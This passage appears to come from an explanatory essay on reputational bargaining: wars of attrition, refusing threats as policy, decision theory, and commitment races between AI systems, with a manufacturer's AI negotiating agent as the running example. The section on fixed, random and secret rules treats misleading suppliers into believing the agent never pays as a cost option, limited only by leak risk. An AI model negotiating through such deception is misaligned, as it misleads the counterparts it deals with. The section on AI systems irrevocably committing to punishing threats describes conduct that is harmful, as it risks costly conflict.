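On these figures, an agent that everyone knows to be reasonable does no worse than one with a 10 per cent chance of being committed. But the table fixes the supplier's demand at 60 per cent, and a supplier facing an agent known to be reasonable has no reason not to demand more. Myerson's result applies to any demand that a committed supplier might make, so an ordinary supplier will imitate the committed supplier with the largest demand. If some committed suppliers ask for 80 per cent, the agent is left with 0.20. Abreu and Gul prove more generally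 that as the agent's chance of being committed falls to zero, an ordinary supplier's share rises to the largest demand it could plausibly be committed to.

Such greed is unprofitable if there is even a 2 per cent chance that the agent is committed. Suppose the agent asks for 60 per cent as before, and the supplier asks for 80 per cent and is still 10 per cent likely to be committed. Accepting would now give the agent just 0.20, so it loses 0.02 by waiting a week. The supplier has to give in at a rate of only 0.05 per week to keep the agent waiting, so its reputation for being committed grows slowly. That reputation would take 46 weeks to reach certainty, while the agent's would take 39. The supplier is now the weaker side, and its expected share is 0.40, compared with 0.56 if it had asked for 60 per cent.

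An AI agent could easily lose this protection, because suppliers that test the same model in private may find that it always settles. They will then conclude that it is not committed to holding out, whatever it writes in the negotiation. A fixed limit in its mandate might restore the protection, as long as suppliers know that some principals set such limits.

### When to stop waiting

The equilibrium gives the agent little guidance about when to give in, because giving in at any date up to 11.5 weeks has the same expected value. But it does provide a test for counterparts who don't follow it: the agent should wait while the supplier's rate of giving in is above 0.2 per week and accept when it falls below that. This threshold is to delay what the break-even probability is to a single threat.

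Suppose past negotiations show that ordinary suppliers give in at a rate of 0.3 per week, and that 10 per cent of suppliers are committed. The overall rate starts at 0.27, so the agent should wait. As ordinary suppliers give in, the committed share of those remaining rises, reaching a third after five weeks. The overall rate has then fallen to 0.2, so the agent should accept. Waiting up to five weeks and then accepting has an expected value of 0.42, slightly more than the 0.40 from accepting at once. If ordinary suppliers give in at only 0.2 per week, the overall rate starts at 0.18 and the agent should accept immediately.

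Waiting can be the better choice if the counterpart's stubbornness may wear off. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model in which some players claim to be committed, behave that way for a long time and then agree to anything. If such players are more common than truly committed ones, the other side does better by waiting. The sales director whose anger will pass by Monday is one of these temporarily stubborn players.

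An agent can secure a minimum share even if it has no idea how the supplier thinks. In another model from the survey, a player announces a series of demands and then has a probability z of being bound by them. The player can guarantee itself a share of 1 / (1 − ln z) against any ordinary opponent whose behaviour makes sense given some belief about the player, even a mistaken one. This share is 0.20 when z is 2 per cent and 0.30 when z is 10 per cent. To get it, the player first asks for exactly this share, then raises its demand over time by just enough to make up for the delay.

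### When committed types are very rare

A 10 per cent chance that a supplier would never budge may seem high, so Abreu and Gul consider what happens as the chance shrinks towards zero on both sides at a similar pace. Usually the delay disappears, and the side that gives in at the lower rate accepts the other's terms almost immediately. Suppose the agent asks for 50 per cent and the supplier for 60 per cent, so that the agent gives in at a rate of 0.5 and the supplier at 0.4. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being committed to its demand, the supplier gives in at once 60 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a million, it does so 94 per cent of the time. When both reputations start out tiny, the contest would have to last long enough for the faster-growing reputation to overtake any fixed head start.

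The more moderate demand wins here because it leaves more for the other side, which makes each week of delay more expensive for them. If there are committed types for nearly every possible demand, this pushes ordinary players towards demands that are compatible. In the limit, player i gets the share

rⱼ / (rᵢ + rⱼ)

so two equally patient players split the gain evenly. If the supplier loses only 5 per cent a week from delay and the manufacturer loses 10 per cent, the supplier gets two thirds. A manufacturer with a month's stock of parts can afford to wait, and in this limit that is worth more than a reputation for toughness.

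Exact ties are an exception. In the original example, both sides ask for 60 per cent and give in at the same rate. If committed types become a thousand times rarer on both sides, the agent still gives in at once 80 per cent of the time, but the contest can now last 46 weeks. Abreu and Gul show that such cases disappear if the demands or the discount rates differ even slightly.

Theorists disagree about what a committed player is, and the prediction depends on the definition. In a variant by Shinsuke Kambe, which Fanning and Wolitzky also describe, players choose their demands freely and may become committed to them only afterwards. They choose demands that add up to exactly the whole, and they agree immediately. With the figures from the example, the agent would get 37 per cent and the supplier 63.

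*Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) also lets committed players choose their demands, but they know in advance that they won't be able to retreat. Its example is Theresa May, who set public "red lines" for Brexit and probably knew better than her counterparts how much crossing them would hurt her at home. This model doesn't give a clear prediction, because when committed players are rare, the possible equilibria range from an immediate even split to delays that leave both sides with almost nothing. A moderate demand still strengthens a player's position. In one equilibrium with a 10 per cent chance that a player is committed, players ask for either a third or four fifths. When one asks for a third and the other for four fifths, the player asking for four fifths gives in at once about 72 per cent of the time.

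### Alternatives, deadlines and third parties

An outside option, such as a second supplier, can remove the advantage of seeming committed. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) studies players who would rather leave than accept a committed opponent's terms. In the example, accepting the supplier's terms gives the agent 0.40, and two ordinary players who each knew the other was ordinary would settle at about 0.50 each. If the agent could earn 0.45 by ordering elsewhere, it would leave once it became convinced that the supplier was committed. Pretending to be committed would therefore drive the agent away, so an ordinary supplier reveals itself as soon as possible. The two then split the gain about evenly, which raises the agent's share from 0.40 to about 0.50 even though it orders nothing from the second supplier. Compte and Jehiel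 reach a similar conclusion when only one side has an outside option, or when the option becomes available only later.

Fanning and Wolitzky note that the agent's alternative deters the pretence only when the demand is fairly greedy. A supplier that asks for 54 per cent leaves the agent 46 per cent, which is better than going elsewhere, so the alternative no longer deters it. The alternative has still pushed the demand down from 60 per cent. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) covers a buyer whose outside option is private. If buyers' values and the possible committed prices are varied enough, then as committed types become rare, the buyer either accepts the seller's price immediately or leaves.

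Deadlines change the timing of agreements. Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, models two sides who know roughly but not exactly when time will run out. Players give in at a rate proportional to what they lose by waiting, which is little until the deadline is near. Most agreements therefore come either at the very start or close to the deadline, and some negotiations fail. If the order must be signed by about the end of June, a supplier that hasn't moved between March and May has given little evidence of being committed, since ordinary suppliers don't move then either. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, finds that a deadline one side can influence shifts bargaining power towards that side.

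A mediator can shorten the contest by asking each side privately whether it would accept a particular deal, and announcing the deal only if both say yes. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, Fanning showed that this helps only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both have accepted. Otherwise an agent that said yes and heard nothing would know that the supplier had said no. It would conclude that the supplier was probably committed and give in, so ordinary suppliers would say no too. In symmetric games between risk-neutral players, a well-designed mediator helps if the committed demand is larger than the probability of commitment. A demand of 0.60 and a probability of 0.10 on both sides easily meet this condition.

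Sometimes a supplier refuses to move because it claims, for instance, that a clause in an older contract entitles it to the higher price. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) model such disputes in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*. A justified player has evidence, never gives in, and issues an ultimatum by taking the dispute to a court or arbitrator as soon as the evidence is ready. An unjustified player can bluff by issuing the same ultimatum. The other side must then either yield or pay to have the case decided.

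The option to issue an ultimatum can hurt a bluffer. A justified supplier would probably have gone to the arbitrator by now, so each week this supplier waits makes its claim less credible. If evidence takes very little time to collect, the agent gets its own terms immediately. The option can also help a bluffer, because when bluffers issue ultimatums faster than justified players do, those who haven't issued one look more credible. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the option helps only for a middle range of initial reputations, and never as justified players become rare. The player's share is then the one in Abreu and Gul's limit, except that its discount rate is replaced by the rate at which chances to issue an ultimatum arrive, if that rate is higher. If both sides have discount rates of 10 per cent and chances arrive at 20 per cent per week, the supplier's share falls from a half to a third.

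The agent should therefore often propose quick arbitration of the supplier's claims. But if both sides can force a decision very quickly, there may also be equilibria in which neither side's reputation grows and the dispute can go on indefinitely.

### Harm during the wait, and hidden costs

So far, delay has been the only source of harm. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, also let the players hurt each other while they wait. The supplier might slow down deliveries under an existing contract until the agent gives in on the new one. If the players are equally patient and committed types are again very rare, shares depend on the difference between the harm to each side. Suppose the slowdown costs the manufacturer 20 per cent of what the new agreement would be worth over the same period, and costs the supplier 5 per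 cent. The agent's share is then (1 − 0.20 + 0.05) / 2, or 42.5 per cent instead of half. If the slowdown hurt both sides equally, the split would stay even, so on this account a supplier gains nothing by damaging itself as badly as its customer, however reckless it looks.

The supplier's costs may also be higher than the agent thinks. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) studies a buyer who doesn't know whether the seller has low or high production costs. If the two costs are far apart and the low one is likely enough, the buyer gains by offering a price that only a low-cost seller could accept. A high-cost seller would lose money at that price, so it holds out and demands the whole surplus. A long delay follows that demand, because otherwise low-cost sellers would make it too. The delay occurs even when committed types are extremely rare, unlike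 in Abreu and Gul's limit. An agent facing such a supplier would learn more by examining the supplier's accounts than by waiting another month.

### What people do in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, implemented Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory. Two players stated their demands at the same time. If the demands clashed, the players entered a continuous-time contest in which they could not change their demands, only wait or give in. In some treatments, a subject's opponent might be a computer that always made the same demand and never gave in, and the subject could not tell whether the opponent was a computer or a person. In a control treatment, every opponent was a person.

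People copied the computer, making its demand more often when it might be present than in the control treatment, as the theory predicts for ordinary players. Some subjects instead opened with demands low enough to be compatible with the computer's. Evolutionary models of bargaining predict such a group, because a type that insists on 60 per cent can thrive only if others ask for 40.

The model predicted the timing less well. Subjects made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than it predicts, and Fanning and Wolitzky add that many still asked for an equal split. If human suppliers behave similarly, they give in more slowly than ordinary players in the model. Under its test for waiting, the agent then has more reason to accept sooner or, better still, to find a second supplier before the contest starts.

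That alternative might not help as much as the theory suggests. The survey reports an experiment in which Heggedal and colleagues added outside options to a similar set-up. Subjects imitated the computer's aggressive demands less often, but they walked away too often, so the total gain did not improve.

Older experiments, in which people could talk and make any offer they liked, also contradict the model's prediction that a player who lowers its demand even slightly will soon give in completely. In the model, any such concession shows that the player is ordinary. Fanning and Wolitzky report that in a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, small changes in a demand did not lead to immediate agreement. The subjects divided the chance of winning a prize. When one player's prize was three times as large as the other's, agreements clustered around two divisions, equal chances and equal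 expected winnings. When the prizes were the same, the subjects always split the chance equally. This suggests that people are more stubborn about divisions they consider fair than about arbitrary numbers. An agent can probably risk a small concession to a human supplier, and it may make more progress by asking why the supplier thinks $60,000 is fair.

Abreu and Gul give an example in which compromise offers matter. A committed supplier might ask for 60 per cent but accept as little as 48. The agent could then settle by offering 48 per cent, whereas in the basic model it would have to concede the full 60.

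### Evidence from eBay

Sanktjohanser cites a finding by Matthew Backus and colleagues that a significant share of negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform end in disagreement after a delay. A model in which committed types are rare does not easily explain this, because two players in such a model fail to agree only if both are committed. If 10 per cent of each side were committed, 1 negotiation in 100 would fail. For a quarter to fail, half of each side would have to be committed. Sanktjohanser takes this evidence as a reason to study populations in which stubbornness is common. In her model, such populations produce either immediate agreement or very long delays.

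Negotiations on eBay may fail for reasons other than stubbornness. Some buyers presumably value the item at less than the seller does, so no price would suit both. Others can buy the same thing from another listing, and may leave as readily as the subjects in Heggedal's experiment. An agent that used eBay's failure rate to estimate how many of its suppliers are committed would therefore get too high a figure and give in too early.

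## Should the agent refuse threats as a standing policy?

When an agent negotiates a thousand orders, suppliers can learn how it responds to threats. Its principal may therefore want a standing policy, which is a rule set in advance for answering them. The rule affects both how many threats the agent receives and how much it loses to each one.

Suppose that 1 per cent of suppliers are committed types and the rest are pretenders. The pretenders will all threaten an agent they know will pay, and leave alone one they know will refuse. As before, paying costs $10,000 and a cancellation costs $100,000. Over 1,000 dealings, an agent that always pays receives 1,000 threats and loses $10 million, while one that always refuses receives only the 10 threats from committed types and loses $1 million.

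Some pretenders might carry out a threat to cancel to test whether the agent's policy is fixed. Each cancellation costs another $100,000, so refusing stays cheaper until about 90 pretenders have cancelled. Cancelling also costs the supplier $30,000, so a supplier has little reason to do this unless it expects many more orders.

Refusal looks worse if most suppliers would never fake a threat, whether from honesty or from fear of losing a customer. If m is the share of committed types, s is the share of the others who would pretend, and p* is the break-even probability, then always refusing is cheaper than always paying when

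m < p*s / (1 − p* + p*s)

When p* is 10 per cent, this limit is 10 per cent if everyone would pretend, about 2.2 per cent if a fifth would, and about 0.55 per cent if one in twenty would. In the last case, if 1 per cent are committed, always paying costs about $595,000, while always refusing still costs $1 million.

Both policies are crude. As in the single-threat game, blanket refusal costs the same as skilled case-by-case play if pretenders never cancel. Here, each costs $1 million. Blanket refusal also protects a principal whose agent would otherwise be talked into paying.

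### How a small chance of stubbornness deters challengers

A policy of refusal deters only suppliers who believe in it, and they know that the principal will sometimes want to make an exception. The economist Reinhard Selten showed how serious this problem is with the example of a chain store that faces one potential rival in each of several towns, in turn. If a rival enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The reason to fight early rivals is to deter later ones. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the store will share. A price war in the second-last town therefore can't change what happens in the last, so the store will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters.

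Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption so that rivals see a small chance that the store is "tough", meaning it benefits from fighting. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight early, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it is ordinary and lead the remaining rivals to enter. A rival with n towns left, including its own, stays out if the chance that the store is tough exceeds bⁿ, where b is the rival's profit from a peaceful entry divided by the difference between that profit and its result in a price war. If b is one half, a chance of one in a thousand keeps rivals out until about ten towns remain.

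In the supplier example, a bluffing supplier gains $10,000 if the agent pays and loses $5,000 in goodwill if the agent refuses, so b is 10/15, or two thirds. If suppliers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent can never pay, pretenders make no threats until the last 17 of the 1,000 dealings. In Kreps and Wilson's main case, the extra cost of refusing one threat rather than paying must also be less than the agent saves when the next supplier makes no threat. This holds if fewer than 20 per cent of threats are real. They add that when this condition fails, early challengers still stay out, but play near the end becomes more complicated.

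Reputation can survive even when every rival knows that the store is ordinary, a point Kreps and Wilson credit to Paul Milgrom. If each rival is unsure whether the others know, the store still has a reason to fight to deter them. So suppliers that have each privately tested the agent's model and found that it gives in may still hesitate to threaten it. A published test with the same result would remove this protection.

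Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar conclusion with a different assumption about what rivals are unsure of. In their model, the firm loses by fighting any one rival, but rivals suspect that it may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. A reputation for fighting is worth more when more rivals remain and when the firm cares more about the future. A manufacturer that places one order a year therefore has little to gain from refusing threats on principle. Some rivals in the model enter even when they are sure of a fight, just as committed suppliers make threats even when they are sure of a refusal.

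Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut newcomers in the early twentieth century. They admit it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter future rivals or only to beat the current ones.

### A guaranteed payoff, and when it fails

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, replaced these particular models with a general guarantee. In their setting, a long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once. The player's "Stackelberg strategy" is the fixed course of action it would most like to commit to. If the opponents assign any positive probability, however small, to the player being a type that always plays this strategy, and the player is patient enough, its payoff in any equilibrium is at least close to what a real commitment would have earned.

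The proof, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, sets out in lecture notes, works by counting surprises. Suppose a supplier thinks that the agent will refuse with a probability below q, and the agent refuses. By Bayes' rule, the agent's reputation for always refusing rises by a factor of at least 1/q. It can never exceed 1, so if it starts at μ, an agent that always refuses can cause at most

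log μ / log q

surprises of this kind. A pretender bluffs only if it expects refusal with a probability below two thirds. An agent with an initial reputation of 1 per cent will therefore meet a bluff at most 11 times, and one with a reputation of one in a million at most 34 times, no matter how many dealings follow. Even if all 11 bluffs ended in cancellation, they would cost $1.1 million, far less than the $9 million that separates the two policies.

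The guarantee assumes that each opponent cares only about its own dealings with the agent. A regular supplier may fear that the agent will treat it badly once it stops making threats, and no record of past refusals can rule this out. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* proves a bound for long-lived opponents, but it is generally lower than this guarantee. Kreps and Wilson find that if the regular supplier may also be tough, the contest becomes a game of chicken, much like the war of attrition. Pei (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining I*, warns that reputation models rarely give sharp predictions when both sides are patient. Wolitzky describes an extreme case, due to Cripps and Thomas, in which two equally patient players want exactly the same outcome and can still both end up with almost nothing.

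Suppliers must also be able to see how the agent answered others, but most commercial negotiations are private. Fudenberg and Levine add that in games where one side moves first, different strategies can look identical. A supplier that expects the agent to reject even a fair request may sell its parts elsewhere and never learn that the agent would have agreed.

Reputations can also fade. Wolitzky reports a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for cases where opponents see only noisy evidence of a long-lived player's actions. Once an ordinary player, one not bound to its policy, has a strong reputation, it gains by making occasional exceptions, and over time these reveal that it isn't bound. A small, constant chance that the player is replaced by a new one prevents this, because opponents can never be sure that old evidence still applies. Replacing the agent's model with a new version might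 have the same effect, though it would lead some counterparts to test the policy again.

### Threats that refusal does not prevent

The refusing agent's entire $1 million loss comes from committed suppliers, whom no policy deters. The loss is moderate only because each supplier can do only $100,000 of harm. A single committed supplier able to do $10 million of harm would wipe out the $9 million that refusal saves, so refusing threats may make sense for ordinary orders but be ruinous for an irreplaceable part.

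A blanket rule also needs a definition of a threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that blackmailers would probably leave alone someone known not to pay, but that blackmail is hard to define. Someone who won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but it seems reasonable to insist on $50, or for a barista to withhold a coffee until the customer pays.

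Suppose 20 more suppliers write to say steel has become so expensive that they would lose less by cancelling than by shipping at the old price. These are honest warnings, because the suppliers would cancel even if they could not ask for money. If the agent treats them as threats and refuses to pay, it loses another $2 million, whereas paying would cost $200,000. One test is to consider what a supplier would do if it knew the agent could not pay. It would still cancel if its warning was honest, but would ship if it was pretending.

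An exception for warnings saves $1.8 million, though it also gives pretenders a reason to fake warnings about steel. The agent can ask for evidence, such as steel invoices, but the saving is gone once 180 pretenders have learned to forge an invoice.

### When both sides commit

Suppliers can adopt standing policies too. If a supplier's software will cancel unless the agent pays, and nobody can alter it, the agent's refusal no longer influences the supplier. Each side then wants to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this pressure could push AI systems to commit before they have thought enough. Which side commits "first" depends on what each side knows when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that learns of its counterpart's commitment while still free to choose will adapt to it, which leaves the agent in the weaker position.

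In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems have each resolved to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other treats any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution that way. Both are standard formulas for a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

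The formulas can give very different results. Suppose a new order creates a gain of $100,000, but a price cap prevents the supplier from taking more than $50,000 of it. The Nash solution gives each side $50,000. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the manufacturer about $67,000 and the supplier $33,000, because the manufacturer's maximum possible gain is twice the supplier's. If the supplier follows the Nash solution and the agent follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, each will see the other's idea of fairness as extortion, and the order can fail even if neither is reckless.

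Kokotajlo labels these claims "weakly held". He considers the objection that humans seldom carry out devastating threats, and replies that a program, unlike a person, can commit irrevocably by changing its code. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution in which each side refuses to model the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the method would stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

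Conditional commitments seem more promising. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* describes agents that bargain through programs, each of which takes information about the other as input. This means neither agent has to lock in a rigid demand or yield to whoever committed first. The agent might refuse threats but accept an even split from any supplier whose program would also accept one. Both sides need a reliable way to inspect or verify the programs, which ordinary suppliers don't yet offer.

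### Is it rational to refuse after the threat has arrived?

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do if a policy of refusal was wise but a threat has come anyway. Under causal decision theory, an agent should compare what each act would bring about from now on. If the supplier is sure to cancel if refused, paying $10,000 is better than losing $100,000. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that, under the same theory, someone building an agent should build one that refuses. The paper proposes that an agent should instead choose the best policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, and then follow it.

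*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes the related view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in a predictor's forecast of the agent. A blackmailer who writes only to people they expect to pay would not have written to an agent whose procedure refuses to pay. The agent should therefore refuse even after receiving the letter.

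Whether refusing is the better policy depends partly on how accurately the supplier can predict the agent's response. Suppose a supplier runs the agent's model in private, sends a threatening letter only if its trials predict payment, and will certainly cancel if the agent refuses. If the trials are right with probability a, an agent that would pay receives the letter with probability a and loses a × $10,000 on average. An agent that would refuse receives it only when the trials are wrong, and loses (1 − a) × $100,000 on average. Refusing is the better policy when a is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. At 95 per cent, refusing costs $5,000 on average and paying costs $9,500, but at 80 per cent, refusing costs $20,000 and paying costs $8,000. This reason to refuse applies only to threats that the supplier makes because it expects them to work, and not to those from an enraged supplier that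 would send the letter whatever the trials predicted.

Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls its advice "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who knows that nothing like it will happen again. The blackmail has already happened, so Schwarz thinks this person should obviously pay. He accepts that people who refuse may do better over a lifetime, but only in some environments, since somebody might equally well set out to punish them for refusing. He also suggests that a simpler way to get the same deterrence is to design an agent that follows causal decision theory but has a vengeful streak. A principal could imitate this by telling its agent to count every $10,000 payment as a loss of $60,000, which would raise the agent's break-even probability from 10 to 60 per cent.

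*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to settle the dispute by starting from a point everybody accepts, that people who can bind themselves in advance not to pay such a blackmailer should do so. The essay treats functional decision theory as a general promise to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. An example adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill shows how much this promise can demand. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times puts a bomb in the left-hand box if it expects someone to take the right-hand one. Taking the right-hand box means a few hours of cleaning. On this theory, someone who sees the bomb should still take the left-hand box and die, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb there.

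A manufacturer doesn't have to settle most of this dispute, because it writes its agent's instructions before any threatening letter arrives, and at that stage both sides give the same advice. It does have to decide whether anyone can override the instructions later. If suppliers learn that a manager always approves payment once a cancellation looks certain, they will treat the agent as one that gives in to threats.

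### One reputation across many negotiations

In the chain-store models, a shared reputation helps its owner, because one fight deters many later rivals. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) finds that it can also hurt its owner. The paper extends Abreu and Gul's war of attrition to a central player who bargains with two opponents at once. The central player is committed either in both negotiations or in neither, and everyone sees every concession. If it gives in to one opponent, the other learns that it is not committed, so it has to give in there as well.

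This matters only if one of the opponents has the strongest reputation of the three. For example, suppose there are two orders worth $100,000 each, and all sides ask for 60 per cent and lose 10 per cent for each week of delay. Supplier A has a 10 per cent chance of being committed, the agent 5 per cent and supplier B 4 per cent. The table shows what an uncommitted player can expect.

| | Separate negotiations | Shared reputation |
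|---|---|---|
| Agent, both orders together | $84,000 | $80,000 |
| Supplier A | $50,000 | $46,000 |
| Supplier B | $40,000 | $44,000 |

Supplier A has no need to give in at first. While A holds out, waiting costs the agent money on both orders, but only B might give in. B therefore has to give in at twice the usual rate to make waiting worthwhile for the agent, and B's reputation grows twice as fast as the agent's. In equilibrium, both reputations must reach A's 10 per cent at the same moment. The agent's would otherwise get there later than B's, so the agent has to give in to both suppliers immediately 21 per cent of the time. If the agent negotiated with B separately, B would be the one to give in immediately, 20 per cent of the time.

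The agent's $4,000 loss does not shrink if committed types become very rare, as long as the three reputations keep the same proportions. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also consider a variant in which the negotiations take place one after the other, and another in which onlookers see that a deal was made but not who gave in. In both, the central player can lose even if all three players start with equal reputations.

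Copies of one AI model resemble this central player in some ways. They share their weights, so a concession by one is evidence about how the others would act. Commercial contracts seem to fit the variant in which onlookers see only that a deal was made, which is less favourable for the agent. Among hundreds of suppliers, at least one will probably have a tougher reputation than the agent.

The fit is good only if one manufacturer runs all the copies. Copies that work for different manufacturers have different mandates, so a concession by one may reveal a generous budget rather than a soft model, and it won't necessarily weaken the others' negotiating positions. Each copy also ignores the other manufacturers' losses, whereas Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's central player weighs both of its negotiations. Each manufacturer therefore has a reason to abandon the policy while benefiting from the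 others' refusals. If 1,000 manufacturers all refuse threats, only committed suppliers send them, so any manufacturer that receives one would save $90,000 by quietly paying.

A principal with many negotiations can reduce the spillover by giving its agents separate, visible limits, so that counterparts can infer little about the other negotiations from a concession in one. It could instead publish a single limit firm enough to give the agent a stronger reputation than any of its suppliers has, in which case the model predicts no loss from sharing it.

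### Fixed, random and secret rules

The table compares several rules over 1,000 dealings with 10 committed suppliers and 990 pretenders who never carry out a threat.

| Agent's rule | What suppliers believe | Threats | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | The truth | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Always refuse | The truth | 10 | $1 million |
| Refuse 75% of threats at random | The truth | 10 | $775,000 |
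| Refuse 60% of threats at random | The truth | 1,000 | $4.6 million |
| Always pay | That it always refuses | 10 | $100,000 |

As in the single-threat game, refusing threats at random more than two thirds of the time beats refusing them all. If the agent refuses only 60 per cent of threats, a bluff earns $1,000 on average, so every pretender sends a threat.

Wolitzky notes that Fudenberg and Levine extended their guarantee in 1992 to players who commit to acting at random, but each answer from such a player is only weak evidence of the rule behind it. Suppliers would need to see roughly 84 answers to tell a refusal rate of 70 per cent from 60 per cent with reasonable confidence. If only committed suppliers write, collecting that many answers takes about 8,400 dealings. Total refusal is easier to verify because a single payment disproves it.

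The cheapest rule in the table is to pay everyone while suppliers believe that the agent never pays. This requires the principal to mislead them. If they find out, the loss rises from $100,000 to $10 million, so the rule has a lower expected loss than honest refusal only if the chance of a leak is below about 9 per cent. Every supplier that receives a payment knows the truth, and others can discover it by running the same model in private.

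Random refusal needs much less secrecy. The principal can publish the refusal rate and hide only which threats the agent will give in to. An outside auditor could make the random draws, so suppliers wouldn't have to infer the rate from the agent's record. The auditor's draw would also settle each case before a manager who sees a real threat could change the answer.

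## Has seeming mad worked in international crises?

Governments sometimes face a leader who may or may not be sane, and who demands land, trade terms or a change of policy under threat of a war or trade war that would hurt both sides. Political scientists have studied how governments respond, using formal models, case histories, statistics and surveys. Most of this research suggests that seeming mad can make leaders' threats more believable but seldom wins them much, partly because it makes their promises less believable.

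### Why two sides fight when a deal would suit both

War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because it harms both sides. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that both would do better to agree beforehand on the outcome a war would produce and avoid the losses from fighting. Suppose two countries dispute land worth $100 million. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20 million. Each can therefore expect $30 million from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than that.

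Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders may still fight. One is that they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose country A makes a final offer without knowing whether war would cost country B $5 million (a tough B) or $20 million (a weak B). A tough B expects $45 million from fighting, and a weak B expects $30 million. A can offer $45 million and be sure of peace, or offer $30 million and risk a war. The lower offer is better for A on average whenever B is less than 37.5 per cent likely to be tough. A tough B would like to tell A that it is tough, but a weak B would say the same thing to get the better offer.

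The other reason is that states can't make binding promises, since no authority exists to enforce them. If the disputed land contains B's border forts, giving it up makes A's next demand harder to resist. A may promise to demand nothing more, but B can't hold A to that promise. Fearon also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because side payments are usually possible.

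A leader who acts mad is claiming that he would suffer very little from a war. Others have good reason to doubt him, because the claim is about private information and he gains if they believe it.

Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" was meant to work even if the leader doesn't seem willing to start a nuclear war. He only has to let the risk of an accidental one grow until the other side gives in, like a climber who edges towards a cliff while roped to his opponent. This risk was high in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet crews shot down an American plane over Cuba against Moscow's instructions.

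Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs that such risks make leaders yield. They studied 19 crises in which one side used nuclear threats to demand concessions, and found leaders expressing much fear of losing control in almost none of them. They explain this by the "illusion of control", a tendency to overestimate one's power over events that is especially common among people in authority. They also compared success rates in more than 200 attempts at military coercion between 1918 and 2001. Countries with nuclear weapons succeeded slightly less often than countries without them. Nuclear powers may have made harder demands, so this doesn't prove that the weapons gave them no leverage, but it is evidence against the idea that shared danger reliably makes opponents back down.

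Acharya and Grillo model the case where a leader might really be crazy. Only one country can be crazy in the simple version described earlier, but in their full model either can be, and the country under attack can make an offer to end the conflict. A sane country has a reputation motive to act crazy to get a better settlement, though not so often that the act stops being convincing. It also has a defence motive to resist often enough that its opponent gains little by acting crazy. In one example, each country is 1 per cent likely to be crazy, and about three quarters of wars are between two sane countries.

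When crazy types are this rare, a sane country would do better if it could commit to acting crazy less often, but nobody would believe the commitment. A reputation for craziness does deter attacks in this model, because a sane country never attacks an opponent that is likely enough to be crazy. But the model's crazy attacker stops after accepting a generous enough offer, and real leaders who seem mad may not.

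### Believable threats and unbelievable promises

A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes the harm less likely. Schelling's example was "One more step and I shoot", which works only if the person believes that stopping will keep them safe. The table uses invented figures to show how a reputation for madness affects both the threat and the assurance of safety.

| How the leader seems | Chance of war if the target refuses | Chance of war if it complies | Reduction from complying |
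|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Mad about one issue | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Mad about everything | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

Suppose war would be five times as bad for the target as making the concession. Complying is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of war by more than 20 percentage points. The threats of the leader who seems mad about everything are twice as believable as those of the leader who seems mad about one issue, but only the second leader gets the concession.

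McManus describes a formal model, developed with Andrew Kydd, in which a state that expects to lose little from war can have more trouble getting its way peacefully, because its target fears that a concession will leave it weaker in the next attack. She adds that a target which expects to fight eventually may prefer to fight now, before the leader gets stronger. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a CEIBS abstract for a talk on later research, likewise concludes that perceived madness makes threats more credible and commitments to peace less credible, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

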